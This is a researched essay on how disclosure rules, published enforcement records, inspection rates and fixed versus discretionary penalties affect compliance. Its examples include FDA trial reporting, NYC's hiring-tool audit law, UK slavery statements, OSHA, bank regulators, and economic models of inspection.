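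Yet most sponsors do report. The FDA's own 2026 analysis found that 29.6 percent of eligible studies had submitted no results, so about 70 percent had. That figure and the 64 percent from 2019 cover different sets of trials, so the difference may not be an improvement. Something other than fines persuaded most sponsors. They may have expected the FDA to start collecting fines one day, or they may obey laws routinely. DeVito and colleagues found that drug and device companies complied more often than universities and hospitals, although both faced the same penalty and a regulator reluctant to impose it, possibly because companies have staff whose job is to file such reports.

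The third of trials that remain unreported are unlikely to be a random sample, because a sponsor whose drug failed has a reason to withhold the results. In March, FDA leaders said that hidden negative results distort the public record on whether products are safe and effective. Doctors who write treatment guidelines badly want these results. They can see which ones are missing, because the registry lists trials even when their results are absent, but they have no way to penalize the sponsors.

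### Hiring algorithms and employers who decide whether the law applies

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. Since July 2023, an employer that uses such a tool has had to commission an independent audit every year, post a summary on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to use a tool with a ratio of 0.3 as long as the employer publishes the figure.

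The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use is a separate violation, according to the text of the law on intro.nyc. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but notes that the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting, so the real maximum is unclear.

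To measure compliance, Wright and colleagues trained 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The employers came mostly from a list of those that hire Cornell graduates. The students found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The students couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies, so the count of notices is probably too low.

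Nobody can tell whether the five percent figure reflects mass disobedience. The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's definition, that means the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and only one of them be required to have an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its use meets the definition, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has no tool, or has concluded that its tool doesn't count. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they and Consumer Reports wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

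Published audits were still rare a year later. By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American firms by revenue. According to an industry report they cite, over 98 percent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers erased old results by posting the new audit at the same web address.

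The published audits had suspiciously good results. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer with a bad result has good reason to hide it, because a rejected applicant could use the published audit as evidence in a federal discrimination suit, which could cost the employer far more than the city's fine.

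The city did little to change that calculation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the law's first two years. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints and had received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells these bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.

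The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt note that the department took the 32 from the Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union research, which had identified companies that published audits. Posting an audit could therefore attract an inspection, while employers that posted nothing stayed off the list. A disclosure rule needs to make silence riskier than disclosure, but a review like this raises the expected penalty for disclosing a flawed audit and leaves the expected penalty for silence near zero.

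The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance. With so few complaints and no review of silent employers, it had little way of finding any. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The accepted recommendations included better handling of complaints, but the department declined to research why complaints were so rare or to build a process for finding violations without them.

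Even with better enforcement, job seekers would get little information they could use. On average the students clicked through 17 pages in search of a notice and 19 in search of an audit, and they often found neither. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the audits they found explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Even an applicant who understood an impact ratio of 0.75 would not know whether the human recruiters did any better, because employers don't have to report on them. The law did affect at least one employer, which told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City in order to comply.

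### Slavery statements and the ease of an empty duty

Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires businesses that operate in Britain and have a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement of what they have done to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their operations and supply chains. The Act sets no fine for failing to publish one. A minister can ask the High Court to order a company to publish, and a company that defied the order could be in contempt of court, but ministers had never sought such an order when a House of Lords committee reviewed the Act in October 2024.

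In 2019, an independent review of the Act, led by the parliamentarians Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, estimated that more than a third of the companies covered were not complying. It attributed this to the lack of penalties and enforcement, and to confusion about what the law required. The figure is an estimate because the government had no definitive list of these companies.

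By that estimate, a rule with no fine achieved roughly the same compliance as the clinical trials rule, which allows fines of $10,000 a day. This is because section 54 is much easier to satisfy. A company can state that it has taken no steps against slavery, or describe the steps it has taken as vaguely as it likes. Such a statement takes an afternoon to write and reveals nothing damaging, so *C* and *L* are both close to zero and even mild embarrassment is enough to make a company publish. A trial sponsor, by contrast, has to release specific numbers that could ruin a product's prospects. The share of firms that file a document is therefore a poor measure of whether a disclosure rule works. If the UK introduced a large fixed fine for missing statements, it would probably get more statements, but the new ones would come from the companies least interested in writing them well.

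### Disclosure that changed conduct without a large fine

Two studies suggest that publicity can sometimes deter violations, as fines are meant to. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, began sending press releases about heavily penalized employers to local media and trade publications. It generally did so when a penalty exceeded a cutoff, which was about $40,000 in most regions. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared what happened after penalties just above and just below the cutoff. The fines in the two groups were almost equal, so any difference had to come from the publicity.

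After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers committed 73 percent fewer violations and had fewer injuries. These workplaces had paid nothing themselves and had only learned what could happen to them. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to get the same improvement as from one press release.

The other study concerns restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County began issuing hygiene grades of A, B or C, based on inspectors' scores, for restaurants to display in their windows. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 percent. Diners switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall, so Jin and Leslie concluded that the restaurants themselves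 had become cleaner.

The finding about hospital admissions has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. When they applied the original method to other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. Their critique leaves open whether customers paid attention to the grades, but it removes the best evidence that the grades made anyone healthier. Johnson's study is stronger because it compares near-identical cases on either side of a cutoff.

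Both programs took the decision to disclose away from the firm. An OSHA inspector found the violation and OSHA wrote the press release. A county inspector scored the kitchen, the restaurant owner could not declare it exempt from grading, and a diner who saw no card in the window could guess that the score was low. In New York, by contrast, the employer decides whether it owes an audit, chooses and pays the auditor, and posts the result on its own website.

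Restaurant grades and the press releases Johnson studied also reached people who could act on them in time. A diner who reads the grade at the door can eat somewhere else. Managers in the same trade and town as the firm named in a press release could fix their own machines before the next inspection. The students searching for bias audits did not get the information in time to use it, and a doctor who notices that a trial result is missing can't get it by changing suppliers.

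These programs are evidence against the claim that transparency works only when a penalty for silence is set in advance, but they don't refute it. OSHA's press releases announced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, so neighboring firms may have been reacting partly to a reminder that the fines were real. Los Angeles also had a penalty available, since it could close a filthy restaurant. Both agencies paid for inspectors, an expense governments hope to avoid when they ask firms to report on themselves.

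Some of these features would be easy to copy. Wright and colleagues suggest that Local Law 144 should cover any tool that reduces applicants to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give it, so that employers could no longer exempt themselves. Like Gerchick and colleagues, they also recommend collecting audits in one place and in a standard format. With both changes, the city could much more easily identify employers that use a tool but have published no audit, and fine them $1,500 a day.

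## What happens when the regulator's own enforcement record becomes public?

Johnson found that press releases about heavy fines made neighboring workplaces safer. Publishing a complete enforcement record can instead make firms less likely to comply, because it also shows them how often violations go unpunished. Hospitals, for example, can already work out from public figures that hiding their prices carries only about a one in a hundred risk of a fine.

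Suppose firms in an industry believe that a breach carries a 30 percent chance of a $10 million fine. The expected penalty is $3 million, so a firm that would gain $1 million from a breach keeps its promise. Then the regulator publishes its files, which show 100 known breaches and five fines. The firm lowers its estimate to 5 percent, which cuts the expected penalty to $500,000. It now expects to profit from breaking its promise, even though the law, the fine and the number of inspectors have not changed. The same is true of every firm that would gain between $500,000 and $3 million from a breach. To deter the firm with $1 million at stake, the fine would now have to be at least $20 million.

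Publication reduces compliance only if firms had overestimated the risk of a penalty. If they had put it at 1 percent, the published record would raise the expected penalty from $100,000 to $500,000, and some firms would start to comply. Publication therefore helps a regulator that is more likely to penalize violations than firms believe.

Firms also need to know how many breaches went unpunished. Five fines could come from an agency that punishes every breach or from one that punishes hardly any. Short records are also hard to interpret. If each breach had a 30 percent chance of leading to a fine, there would be a 34 percent chance of no fines after three breaches. In an industry with only a handful of firms, such as frontier AI, a record with no fines is weak evidence of leniency, although executives may not see it that way.

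### What a firm learns from missed audits

A firm can also learn from the absence of an audit. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models repeated dealings between a firm and an inspector, neither of whom knows the other's type. The firm either always complies or violates whenever it would benefit. The inspector either can choose how much effort to make or is "constrained", meaning that a lasting obstacle, such as a lack of access to information, keeps audits rare. An unconstrained inspector sometimes fails to complete an audit, but even with little effort completes more audits than a constrained one. Both sides see whether an audit took place. An audit may miss a violation, but if it finds one, the relationship ends, as it would if the firm lost its license.

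Under these assumptions, every missed audit makes the firm more confident that its inspector is constrained. In one of Lukyanov's numerical examples, a constrained inspector audits 2 percent of the time, an able inspector audits 80 percent of the time when trying hard, and the firm initially considers the two types equally likely. The figures in the table were calculated by applying Bayes' rule to those numbers, assuming for simplicity that an able inspector always tries hard.

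| What the firm has seen | Chance that the inspector is constrained | Expected chance of an audit next period |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 41% |
| One missed audit | 83% | 15% |
| Two missed audits | 96% | 5% |
| Two missed audits, then an audit that finds nothing | 38% | 51% |

A firm that thinks only about the current period violates if it expects an audit with a probability below

*p*\* = *g* / [*d*(*g* + *f*)]

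where *g* is the gain from an undetected violation, *f* is the penalty and *d* is the chance that an audit finds the violation. In the example, *g* is 1, *f* is 4 and *d* is 0.9, so the threshold is 22 percent and a single missed audit takes the firm below it. An able inspector who expects violations will try as hard as possible, but the firm can't see effort. If the next audit also fails to happen, the firm becomes still more confident that nobody is coming. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap. Every firm willing to violate does so while able inspectors are doing all they can, and neither type of inspector has become any weaker.

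He proves that, under certain conditions on the payoffs, a long enough run of missed audits leads to this trap if the inspector isn't already too confident of the firm's honesty. The run needed to guarantee it can be very long, because a firm that cares about future profits may comply even when audits are unlikely, rather than risk losing those profits by being caught. If both sides value the next period half as much as the current one, 61 missed audits in a row guarantee the trap. If they value it 90 percent as much, the guarantee takes 575, or about 144 years at one period per quarter. Firms might start violating long before that, but the theorem is much better evidence that the trap can occur than that it often does.

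The last row of the table shows that after a single audit, even one that finds nothing, the firm considers another audit more likely than it did at the start. A regulator that publishes only its sanctions loses this benefit, because other firms never hear about the audits that found nothing. Lukyanov's results also assume a record that includes those audits, so they don't apply to a list of fines alone, such as the one CMS publishes. But a clean audit also makes the inspector think better of the firm, which may weaken the case for auditing it hard.

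Reliable audit capacity also limits how much a missed audit lowers the firm's expectation of future audits. Suppose that a constrained inspector could manage 15 percent of audits and an able one only 67 percent. The firm would still start by expecting an audit 41 percent of the time, but after one missed audit its estimate would fall to 30 percent rather than 15. Lukyanov proves that raising the minimum and lowering the maximum in this way always has this effect. The benefit to the public can be tiny, however. In his example of the resulting harm, the change reduces expected losses over two periods by less than 0.2 percent.

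### When firms see how others are treated

In Lukyanov's model, the firm learns only from its own inspector. In *Peer Learning, Enforcement, and Reputation*, Chen, Du and colleagues ask what happens when firms can watch each other. Their model has two periods. Self-interested firms are unsure how strict the regulator is, and they test it by misbehaving. The regulator wants a reputation for strictness but is "sequentially rational", meaning that at each stage it does whatever serves it best from then on and can't commit to punishing later. The model has a transparent version, in which firms see each other's misconduct and the regulator's response to it, and an opaque version, in which they see neither.

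When the enforcement record is public, one firm's misconduct affects other firms in two ways. They learn about the regulator from its response, and the regulator's concern for its reputation changes the enforcement they can expect. If that concern is strong, it weakens the enforcement they expect, and this outweighs the effect of the information, so transparency encourages misconduct. If the concern is weaker, both effects deter misconduct. Chen and colleagues conclude that a strong reputation always benefits the regulator when enforcement is opaque but often backfires when it is transparent.

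A regulator's concern for its reputation for toughness could make firms behave worse. For instance, officials who have just made a public example of one company have less need to show they are tough in the next case, and the next company knows this. The regulator's inability to commit therefore matters. If it could promise to pursue every case, firms would have no reason to test whether it would.

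How long firms expect to deal with the regulator matters too. *Inducing Good Behavior via Reputation* shows that a patient regulator can prevent misconduct in the long run, at no cost, through reputation alone if firms are short-sighted. If firms are patient and stay in business for many periods, reputation can't secure permanent good behavior in equilibria where they occasionally experiment with a breach. Large companies that have dealt with the same agency for decades look more like patient firms.

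A computer simulation, *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), suggests that clearer rules and enforcement signals may help firms find loopholes and copy one another's tricks. This is weak evidence, because the simulation's code makes firms more likely to copy a profitable strategy as the rules become easier for a machine to apply.

Managers may also react more to a vivid case than to a statistic. D'Acunto, Weber and Xie (2023), in *Punish One, Teach A Hundred*, studied what happened after the Chinese authorities punished listed state-owned companies for fraudulent loan guarantees. State-owned companies in the same place or industry cut their guarantees by more than other firms did, even though all of them had access to the same information. D'Acunto and colleagues suggest managers may overreact when a peer's punishment is salient. A regulator that publicizes individual cases might therefore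 deter more breaches than its overall record would justify, at least until someone calculates what share of breaches it punishes.

### How publication changes the regulator

In the invented industry, the regulator keeps fining 5 percent of breaches after it makes its enforcement record public. But officials who know the public is watching may start to bring more cases, and the old record would then understate the risk of being fined.

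The clearest example comes from American bank regulators, which generally kept their enforcement orders private until 1989. That year, Congress responded to a wave of savings-and-loan failures with a law that, among other things, required the regulators to publish them. Anya Kleymenova of the Federal Reserve Board and Rimmy Tomy of the University of Chicago's business school compared the earlier private orders with those issued between 1989 and 1997. They reconstructed the private orders from public termination documents and from a set of 1983 and 1984 orders that they collected by hand from the National Archives.

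Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* reports that regulators intervened more often and earlier once their orders were public. Orders also became more closely tied to a bank's condition. Before orders became public, a bank at the 75th percentile for bad assets was 1.48 times more likely to receive one than a bank at the 25th percentile, and afterwards 1.75 times more likely.

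These before-and-after figures could reflect a general crackdown after the savings-and-loan crisis, but the geographical pattern is harder to explain that way. Compared with the earlier period, regulators were 40 percent more likely to issue orders in counties with higher newspaper circulation, and they intervened there 31 percent faster. A crackdown unrelated to publicity should have reached counties with lower circulation as well.

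After publication began, the orders became 46 percent longer, contained more boilerplate, and required 5.5 more years of education to understand. Kleymenova and Tomy attribute these changes to the regulators' concern for their own reputations. Publication also made an order far more damaging to a bank, because depositors withdrew their money. Banks under an order were 36 to 45 percent more likely to fail than when orders were private, and they failed nearly nine months sooner, even though their capital improved slightly. Publication therefore made sanctions more likely and added a penalty whose size no statute had specified.

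Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises American stock markets, review companies' financial reports and send "comment letters" when something looks doubtful. The SEC began posting this correspondence online for reports filed after August 1, 2004. Staff use comment letters to question companies, not to fine them, so the change revealed more about the agency's inspections than its sanctions.

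Miguel Duro, Jonas Heese and Gaizka Ormazábal examined 11,215 of these reviews from 1998 to 2013, of which 3,292 were private and 7,923 public. They measured how strongly share prices responded to surprises in company earnings, reasoning that investors react more to numbers they trust. According to IESE's *The supervision of listed companies* (2018), the response was stronger after the review letters became public, especially at companies with many institutional investors, who probably read the letters closely. Duro writes in *The Effect of Enforcement Transparency* that the letters had a weak effect on companies' reporting while private but appear to be effective once public.

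It is less clear whether the SEC itself worked harder. Duro and his coauthors found no conclusive evidence that it did, and the letters tended to get shorter and cover fewer topics even though the number of supervisors grew. Rui Guo and Xiaoli Tian measured effort more directly, using records of which company filings the SEC's staff opened. In Duke University's *Regulatory Transparency and Regulators' Effort* (2024), they report that staff opened more filings, read a larger part of each and finished their reviews sooner. Companies with signs of fraud were also more likely to face an investigation after receiving a letter, and this link strengthened under the new policy.

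Both findings could be right. Staff may have read more and dropped the weaker questions because outsiders could now criticize their letters. But all this evidence comes from one change at one agency, two years after Congress had overhauled American accounting law, and anyone could already request the letters under freedom of information rules. Guo and Tian also mention that publication might have had the opposite effect, because evidence from consumer markets suggests that officials whose inspection results are public may become lenient to avoid confrontation.

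Regulators can also react to embarrassing information that isn't about enforcement. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Does the SEC Respond to Reputation Shocks?* (2026) describes a scandal over personal misconduct by fewer than 1 percent of the SEC's employees. The misconduct had no obvious connection with their competence, yet the scandal measurably affected the agency's investigations and enforcement actions. The offices involved investigated more intensively for a short time. If an agency's response to publicity fades that quickly, a firm planning several years ahead has less reason to fear that response.

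### Predictable audits in Chile's fish markets

Firms can sometimes work out an inspector's habits without a published record. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2021) ran a randomized trial with Chile's fisheries agency, which was trying to stop market vendors from selling illegal fish. The agency audited vendors on different schedules, and mystery shoppers checked what they sold from day to day. Audits on a predictable schedule were less effective. More surprisingly, very frequent audits were also less effective, because they gave vendors more opportunities to learn how to get around the rules.

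An earlier version of the study, *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), shows how fast sellers adapted. The restrictions applied to fresh hake, and the share of hake sellers offering a "frozen" variety rose from 1.5 percent at the beginning of September to 16 percent in the week of September 3 to 9, 53 percent the week after, and 71 percent by the end of the month. Other vendors hid their fish. When the researchers counted only the fresh hake on open display, audits appeared to reduce sales more than a campaign that asked consumers not to buy it. When they also counted the hidden and supposedly frozen fish, the campaign had the larger effect. The 2021 version is more cautious and describes the campaign as almost as cost-effective as audits. The Chilean government chose to expand the campaign.

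Because the trial measured actual sales rather than complaints or official findings, it is unusually good evidence on what inspected firms learn. But it doesn't test the publication of past sanctions, and vendors who could have predicted only the yearly number of audits might have gained much less than those who could predict the day of an audit.

Advance notice can even be useful if the only way to prepare for an inspection is to comply. A company that expects an audit of its accounts has few options easier than improving them, whereas a fishmonger can relabel a hake in seconds. Chicago Booth's *Increased Enforcement Can Drive Down Stock Values* reports that a British financial reporting regulator that began work in the early 1990s announced which industries it would concentrate on, and that disclosure in those industries appears to have improved. Share prices there fell by up to 1.5 percent,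 so investors seem to have thought the scrutiny cost them more than it was worth.

### Publishing unequal penalties

A regulator's record also lets firms compare their punishments. Kogler, Olsen and colleagues, in *The effect of transparent unequal penalty rates on safety compliance*, tested how people react to such comparisons. They recruited 666 people in the UK to play owners of small or big toy companies. In each of 18 rounds, players decided how much of a required safety cost to pay. For half the players, both sizes of company faced a penalty of 50 percent of any cost they evaded. For the rest, small companies faced 50 percent and big ones 150 percent. Some players knew only their own rate, while others also knew the rate for the other size of company.

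The heavier penalty seemed to work when players didn't know the other penalty rate. The regression results imply that big companies then paid about 74 percent of their safety costs and small ones 62 percent. When players knew that the rates were unequal, big companies paid about 70 percent and small ones 69 percent. Kogler and colleagues conclude that openness made the higher penalty a weaker deterrent and suggest that openness can backfire.

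The data support this only weakly. The gap narrowed mainly because small companies paid more, not because big ones paid less. The test of whether openness changed the effect of the higher rate gave a *p*-value of 0.400, so chance could easily have produced a difference this large. Players who knew both rates also didn't judge the unequal scheme to be significantly less fair than the equal one.

The experiment is more convincing on the probability of an audit. Raising it from 10 to 20 percent increased compliance by 15 percentage points. Tripling the penalty rate for big companies increased their compliance by about 13 points when they knew only their own rate and by about 10 when they knew both rates. Doubling the audit probability did at least as much as tripling the penalty. The comparison is imperfect because each player's audit probability changed from round to round while their penalty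 rate stayed the same, which may have made the audits more noticeable.

### What a fixed sanction can repair

When officials choose the amount of each fine, a published record can show that fines are both rarer and smaller than firms expected. Suppose that the $10 million in the invented industry was only a cap and that the five fines averaged $2 million. Publishing the files would then reduce the expected penalty from $3 million to $100,000, rather than to $500,000. A fixed fine prevents the further drop from $500,000 to $100,000, because firms know the amount before they see any record, and officials can't quietly lower it after they have established a reputation for being strict.

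Setting the amount of a penalty in advance does much less about unequal treatment. In Kogler's experiment, the researchers set every penalty rate in advance, including the unequal ones. If firms resent paying a higher rate than their competitors, publishing the rates in a statute will only make the difference easier to see. Charging every firm the same percentage of turnover would avoid that problem. A legislature also cannot set the part of a penalty that depositors or customers impose, which could be fatal for the American banks.

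The larger gap is that a statute that fixes only the amount of the penalty still lets the regulator choose whether to bring a case. In Chen's model, the regulator fails to punish because it makes that choice. In Lukyanov's example, a legislature could escape the trap by raising the penalty from 4 times the gain to about 55 times, which would deter even a firm certain that its inspector was constrained. But if constrained inspectors audited only 0.2 percent of the time, the penalty would have to be about 555 times the gain, and if they never audited, no penalty would be enough. The clinical trials rule is close to that last case, because sponsors could see that by April 2026 the FDA had never collected its daily fine.

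To publish the record without weakening deterrence, a legislature would have to set a minimum audit rate as well as a fine for breaches. In the invented industry, an inspector could audit one randomly chosen firm in ten thoroughly each year and publish every result, including the clean ones. Firms would know the audit rate but not which of them would be audited next. If these audits never missed a breach and a fixed $10 million fine always followed, the expected penalty would be $1 million, just enough to deter the firm that had started to cheat.

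## Should the penalty be fixed in advance or left to the regulator?

Suppose the only hospital in a rural county refuses to post its prices, and the law allows a fine of up to $2 million. Before the breach, the regulator wants the hospital to believe it would pay the full amount. Afterwards, the regulator has good reasons not to seek that much. A lawsuit would take lawyers away from other cases, the hospital's staff might stop answering the agency's informal questions, and a $2 million fine could close the emergency room. The money would go to the treasury, and it couldn't undo the months patients went without prices. A $50,000 settlement may then seem sensible to the regulator. If the hospital's managers foresaw all this, the threat of a $2 million fine wouldn't have deterred them.

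The regulator would like to threaten a punishment that it won't want to carry out after a breach. Economists call this the commitment problem, though here it concerns the regulator's promise, not the firm's. A statute that fixes the penalty stops officials from bargaining it down, but they can still drop the case or avoid looking for the breach.

### The inspection game

A simple game shows how much a fixed fine can achieve by itself. A firm gains *g* from a breach and pays a fine *F* if an inspector checks. Each check costs the inspector *k*, and catching a breach is worth *b* to the inspector. The fine goes to the treasury, so *b* comes from other benefits to the agency, such as stopping the harm early or impressing the legislators who set its budget. The fine exceeds the firm's gain (*F* > *g*), a catch is worth more than a check costs (*b* > *k*), and each side chooses without seeing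 what the other has done.

No predictable pattern can last. If firms always complied, the inspector would save money by staying in the office, and then firms would start to breach. If they always breached, the inspector would check everyone, and then they would comply. The game settles only when both sides are unpredictable, which requires each to be indifferent between its two options:

1. A firm that breaches expects *g* − *qF*, where *q* is the chance of an inspection, and a firm that complies gets nothing extra. The two are equal when *q* = *g*/*F*.
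2. An inspector who checks expects *rb* − *k*, where *r* is the chance that the firm is in breach, and one who stays away gets nothing. The two are equal when *r* = *k*/*b*.

Suppose a breach is worth $2 million to the firm, the fine is $20 million, a check costs the agency $100,000, and catching a breach is worth $500,000 to the agency. The agency then checks 10 percent of firms, and 20 percent of firms breach. The table shows what happens among 100 such firms if the legislature doubles the fine.

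| Among 100 firms | Fine of $20 million | Fine of $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector decides each time** | | |
| Inspections | 10 | 5 |
| Breaches | 20 | 20 |
| Breaches that nobody catches | 18 | 19 |
| **Law sets the inspection rate** | | |
| Inspections | Just over 10 | Just over 5 |
| Breaches | 0 | 0 |

When the inspector is free to choose whether to inspect, doubling the fine halves the number of inspections but does not change the number of breaches. If fewer than 20 percent of firms breached, inspections would cost the agency more than they brought in, so the inspector would stop making them and firms would breach more. The only benefit of the larger fine is that the agency spends less on inspections.

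A fixed amount still matters if officials would otherwise settle for too little. Suppose the $20 million is only a cap and officials routinely accept $1 million. A firm gains $2 million by breaching, so every firm breaches even if the inspector checks all of them. In this game, fixing the fine at $20 million cuts the breach rate from 100 percent to 20 percent, and fixing it at $40 million doesn't lower the rate any further.

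That last result depends on *b* staying the same when the fine goes up. If the agency kept a tenth of every fine, raising the fine from $20 million to $40 million would increase the value of a catch to the agency from $2.5 million to $4.5 million, and the breach rate would fall from 4 percent to about 2 percent. But the agency would also profit from penalizing firms that had complied. If instead firms fought the larger fine so hard in court that a catch was worth only $250,000 to the agency, the breach rate would rise from 20 percent to 40 percent.

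### Fixing the inspection rate as well

If the law required the regulator to inspect slightly more than 10 percent of firms, chosen at random, no firm would gain by breaching. The inspections would cost about the same as before. A larger fine does help here, because at $40 million the law could require half as many inspections and still prevent every breach.

The required inspections would also find nothing year after year, because they would be deterring violations. An agency head looking for savings would be tempted to cut them, and the first year of cuts might pass without trouble. A minimum inspection rate therefore needs protection from the agency, such as a separate budget and an outside body to select firms at random.

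Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, ask whether an inspector who can't be bound in this way might have some other reason to keep checking. They note that the standard economics of enforcement, beginning with Becker, usually assumes that the government sticks to its inspection policy. In their model it doesn't have to. Opportunities to cheat come and go, as when an accounting loophole spreads and the authorities later close it. The inspector can't see whether the loophole is open and learns about it only by catching someone. Che and colleagues compare three ways of using what past inspections found:

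- A static inspector ignores past catches and always inspects at the same rate.
- A myopic inspector uses past catches to estimate the current risk, but checks only when a check is worth its cost today.
- A forward-looking inspector also counts what a check would reveal about the risk tomorrow.

With a static or myopic inspector, a higher penalty doesn't reduce breaches, just as in the simple game. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the loophole is open half the time, and the formula for the static inspector implies that firms exploit 75 percent of their opportunities, however far the penalty exceeds their gain. The myopic inspector has more information than the static one but does no better overall. She stops inspecting whatever seems safe, so she doesn't find out when it becomes dangerous again. Tips from whistleblowers or victims can help her because they come from areas she isn't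 inspecting.

The forward-looking inspector checks more often than today's risk would justify because she wants the information. When firms know this, her desire for information partly takes the place of a binding promise, so they breach less often than they would under a myopic inspector. Raising the penalty reduces breaches further.

This advantage disappears if firms can see the same record of catches as the inspector. They then adjust their breaches to her current estimate of the risk, and in the equilibria that Che and colleagues consider, all three inspectors suffer equal losses. This is another way that publishing an enforcement record can weaken deterrence, but only when the inspector is free to choose.

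A promise to inspect can nonetheless cost too much. *Green antitrust conundrum* (Hashimzade, Hatsor and Jelnov, 2024) studies firms that ask a competition authority for permission to fix prices, claiming they need the extra revenue to pay for cleaner technology. The authority can't see what the technology costs, so firms whose technology is cheap can still charge the high price and keep the difference. An inspector who sees a high price can investigate and collect a fine if the technology turns out to be cheap.

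Suppose that an investigation costs $1 million and the fine is $10 million. If the inspector thinks there is a 95 percent chance that the technology really is expensive, an investigation will bring in $500,000 on average, less than it costs, so she won't investigate. Once her confidence passes 90 percent, she never investigates, and every firm with cheap technology overcharges without risk. Promising to investigate every high price would stop all overcharging, but the inspector would then have to pay to investigate honest firms.

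Hashimzade and colleagues find that a binding promise to investigate every case is worth making if investigations are cheap and the authority is fairly sure what the technology costs, or if investigations are expensive and the authority is very unsure. In the second situation, an authority with discretion already investigates some of the time, and firms overcharge more as investigations become more expensive, so the promise prevents more harm. The comparison is somewhat unfair to binding promises because it considers no other kind. When the fine is well above the gain from cheating, a promise to investigate a random share of cases would deter firms at a fraction of the expense.

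### What officials know that legislators don't

All the firms in the game are identical, so an official has nothing to use judgment about. Real firms differ, and legislators writing a penalty know much less about them than an inspector who has visited the site.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) gives the classic account of this choice. The content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, is set before anyone acts. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court decides afterwards what was required. Somebody has to work out what conduct is reasonable in either case, and the question is when it is cheapest to do so. If it takes a $500,000 study to find the right penalty for some kind of breach, and the breach happens 100 times a year, it makes sense to do the study once and publish the answer. If the breach may never happen, it is better to wait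 and pay for the study only if it does. Firms are also more likely to follow a rule, because they can find out cheaply what it requires before they act.

Kaplow separates the question of when the law's content is set from how detailed it is, since a rule can be complicated and a standard crude. One sum can't suit every case, as critics of fixed penalties often object, but that is as much a reason for a longer schedule of penalties as for discretion. The argument for discretion is strongest when the relevant facts emerge only after the law has passed.

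Deciding whom to inspect depends heavily on such facts. A legislature could not, for example, have listed in a statute the New York City buildings with the worst illegally divided apartments. The city used to send inspectors to check the complaints that sounded most serious, and 13 percent of visits found conditions bad enough for an order to vacate. According to a history that Che and colleagues quote, the figure passed 70 percent after analysts combined the city's databases to predict where the worst buildings were.

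The best evidence on this point comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Its pollution regulator could close a plant, cut off its utilities or make it install equipment, but had too few qualified inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules required. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the regulator that tested the effect of visiting plants that often. According to a summary with the same title by J-PAL, the research network that supported the trial, the researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to extra inspections. Each of the 481 got one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average. The regulator's staff made the visits but couldn't choose which plants got them.

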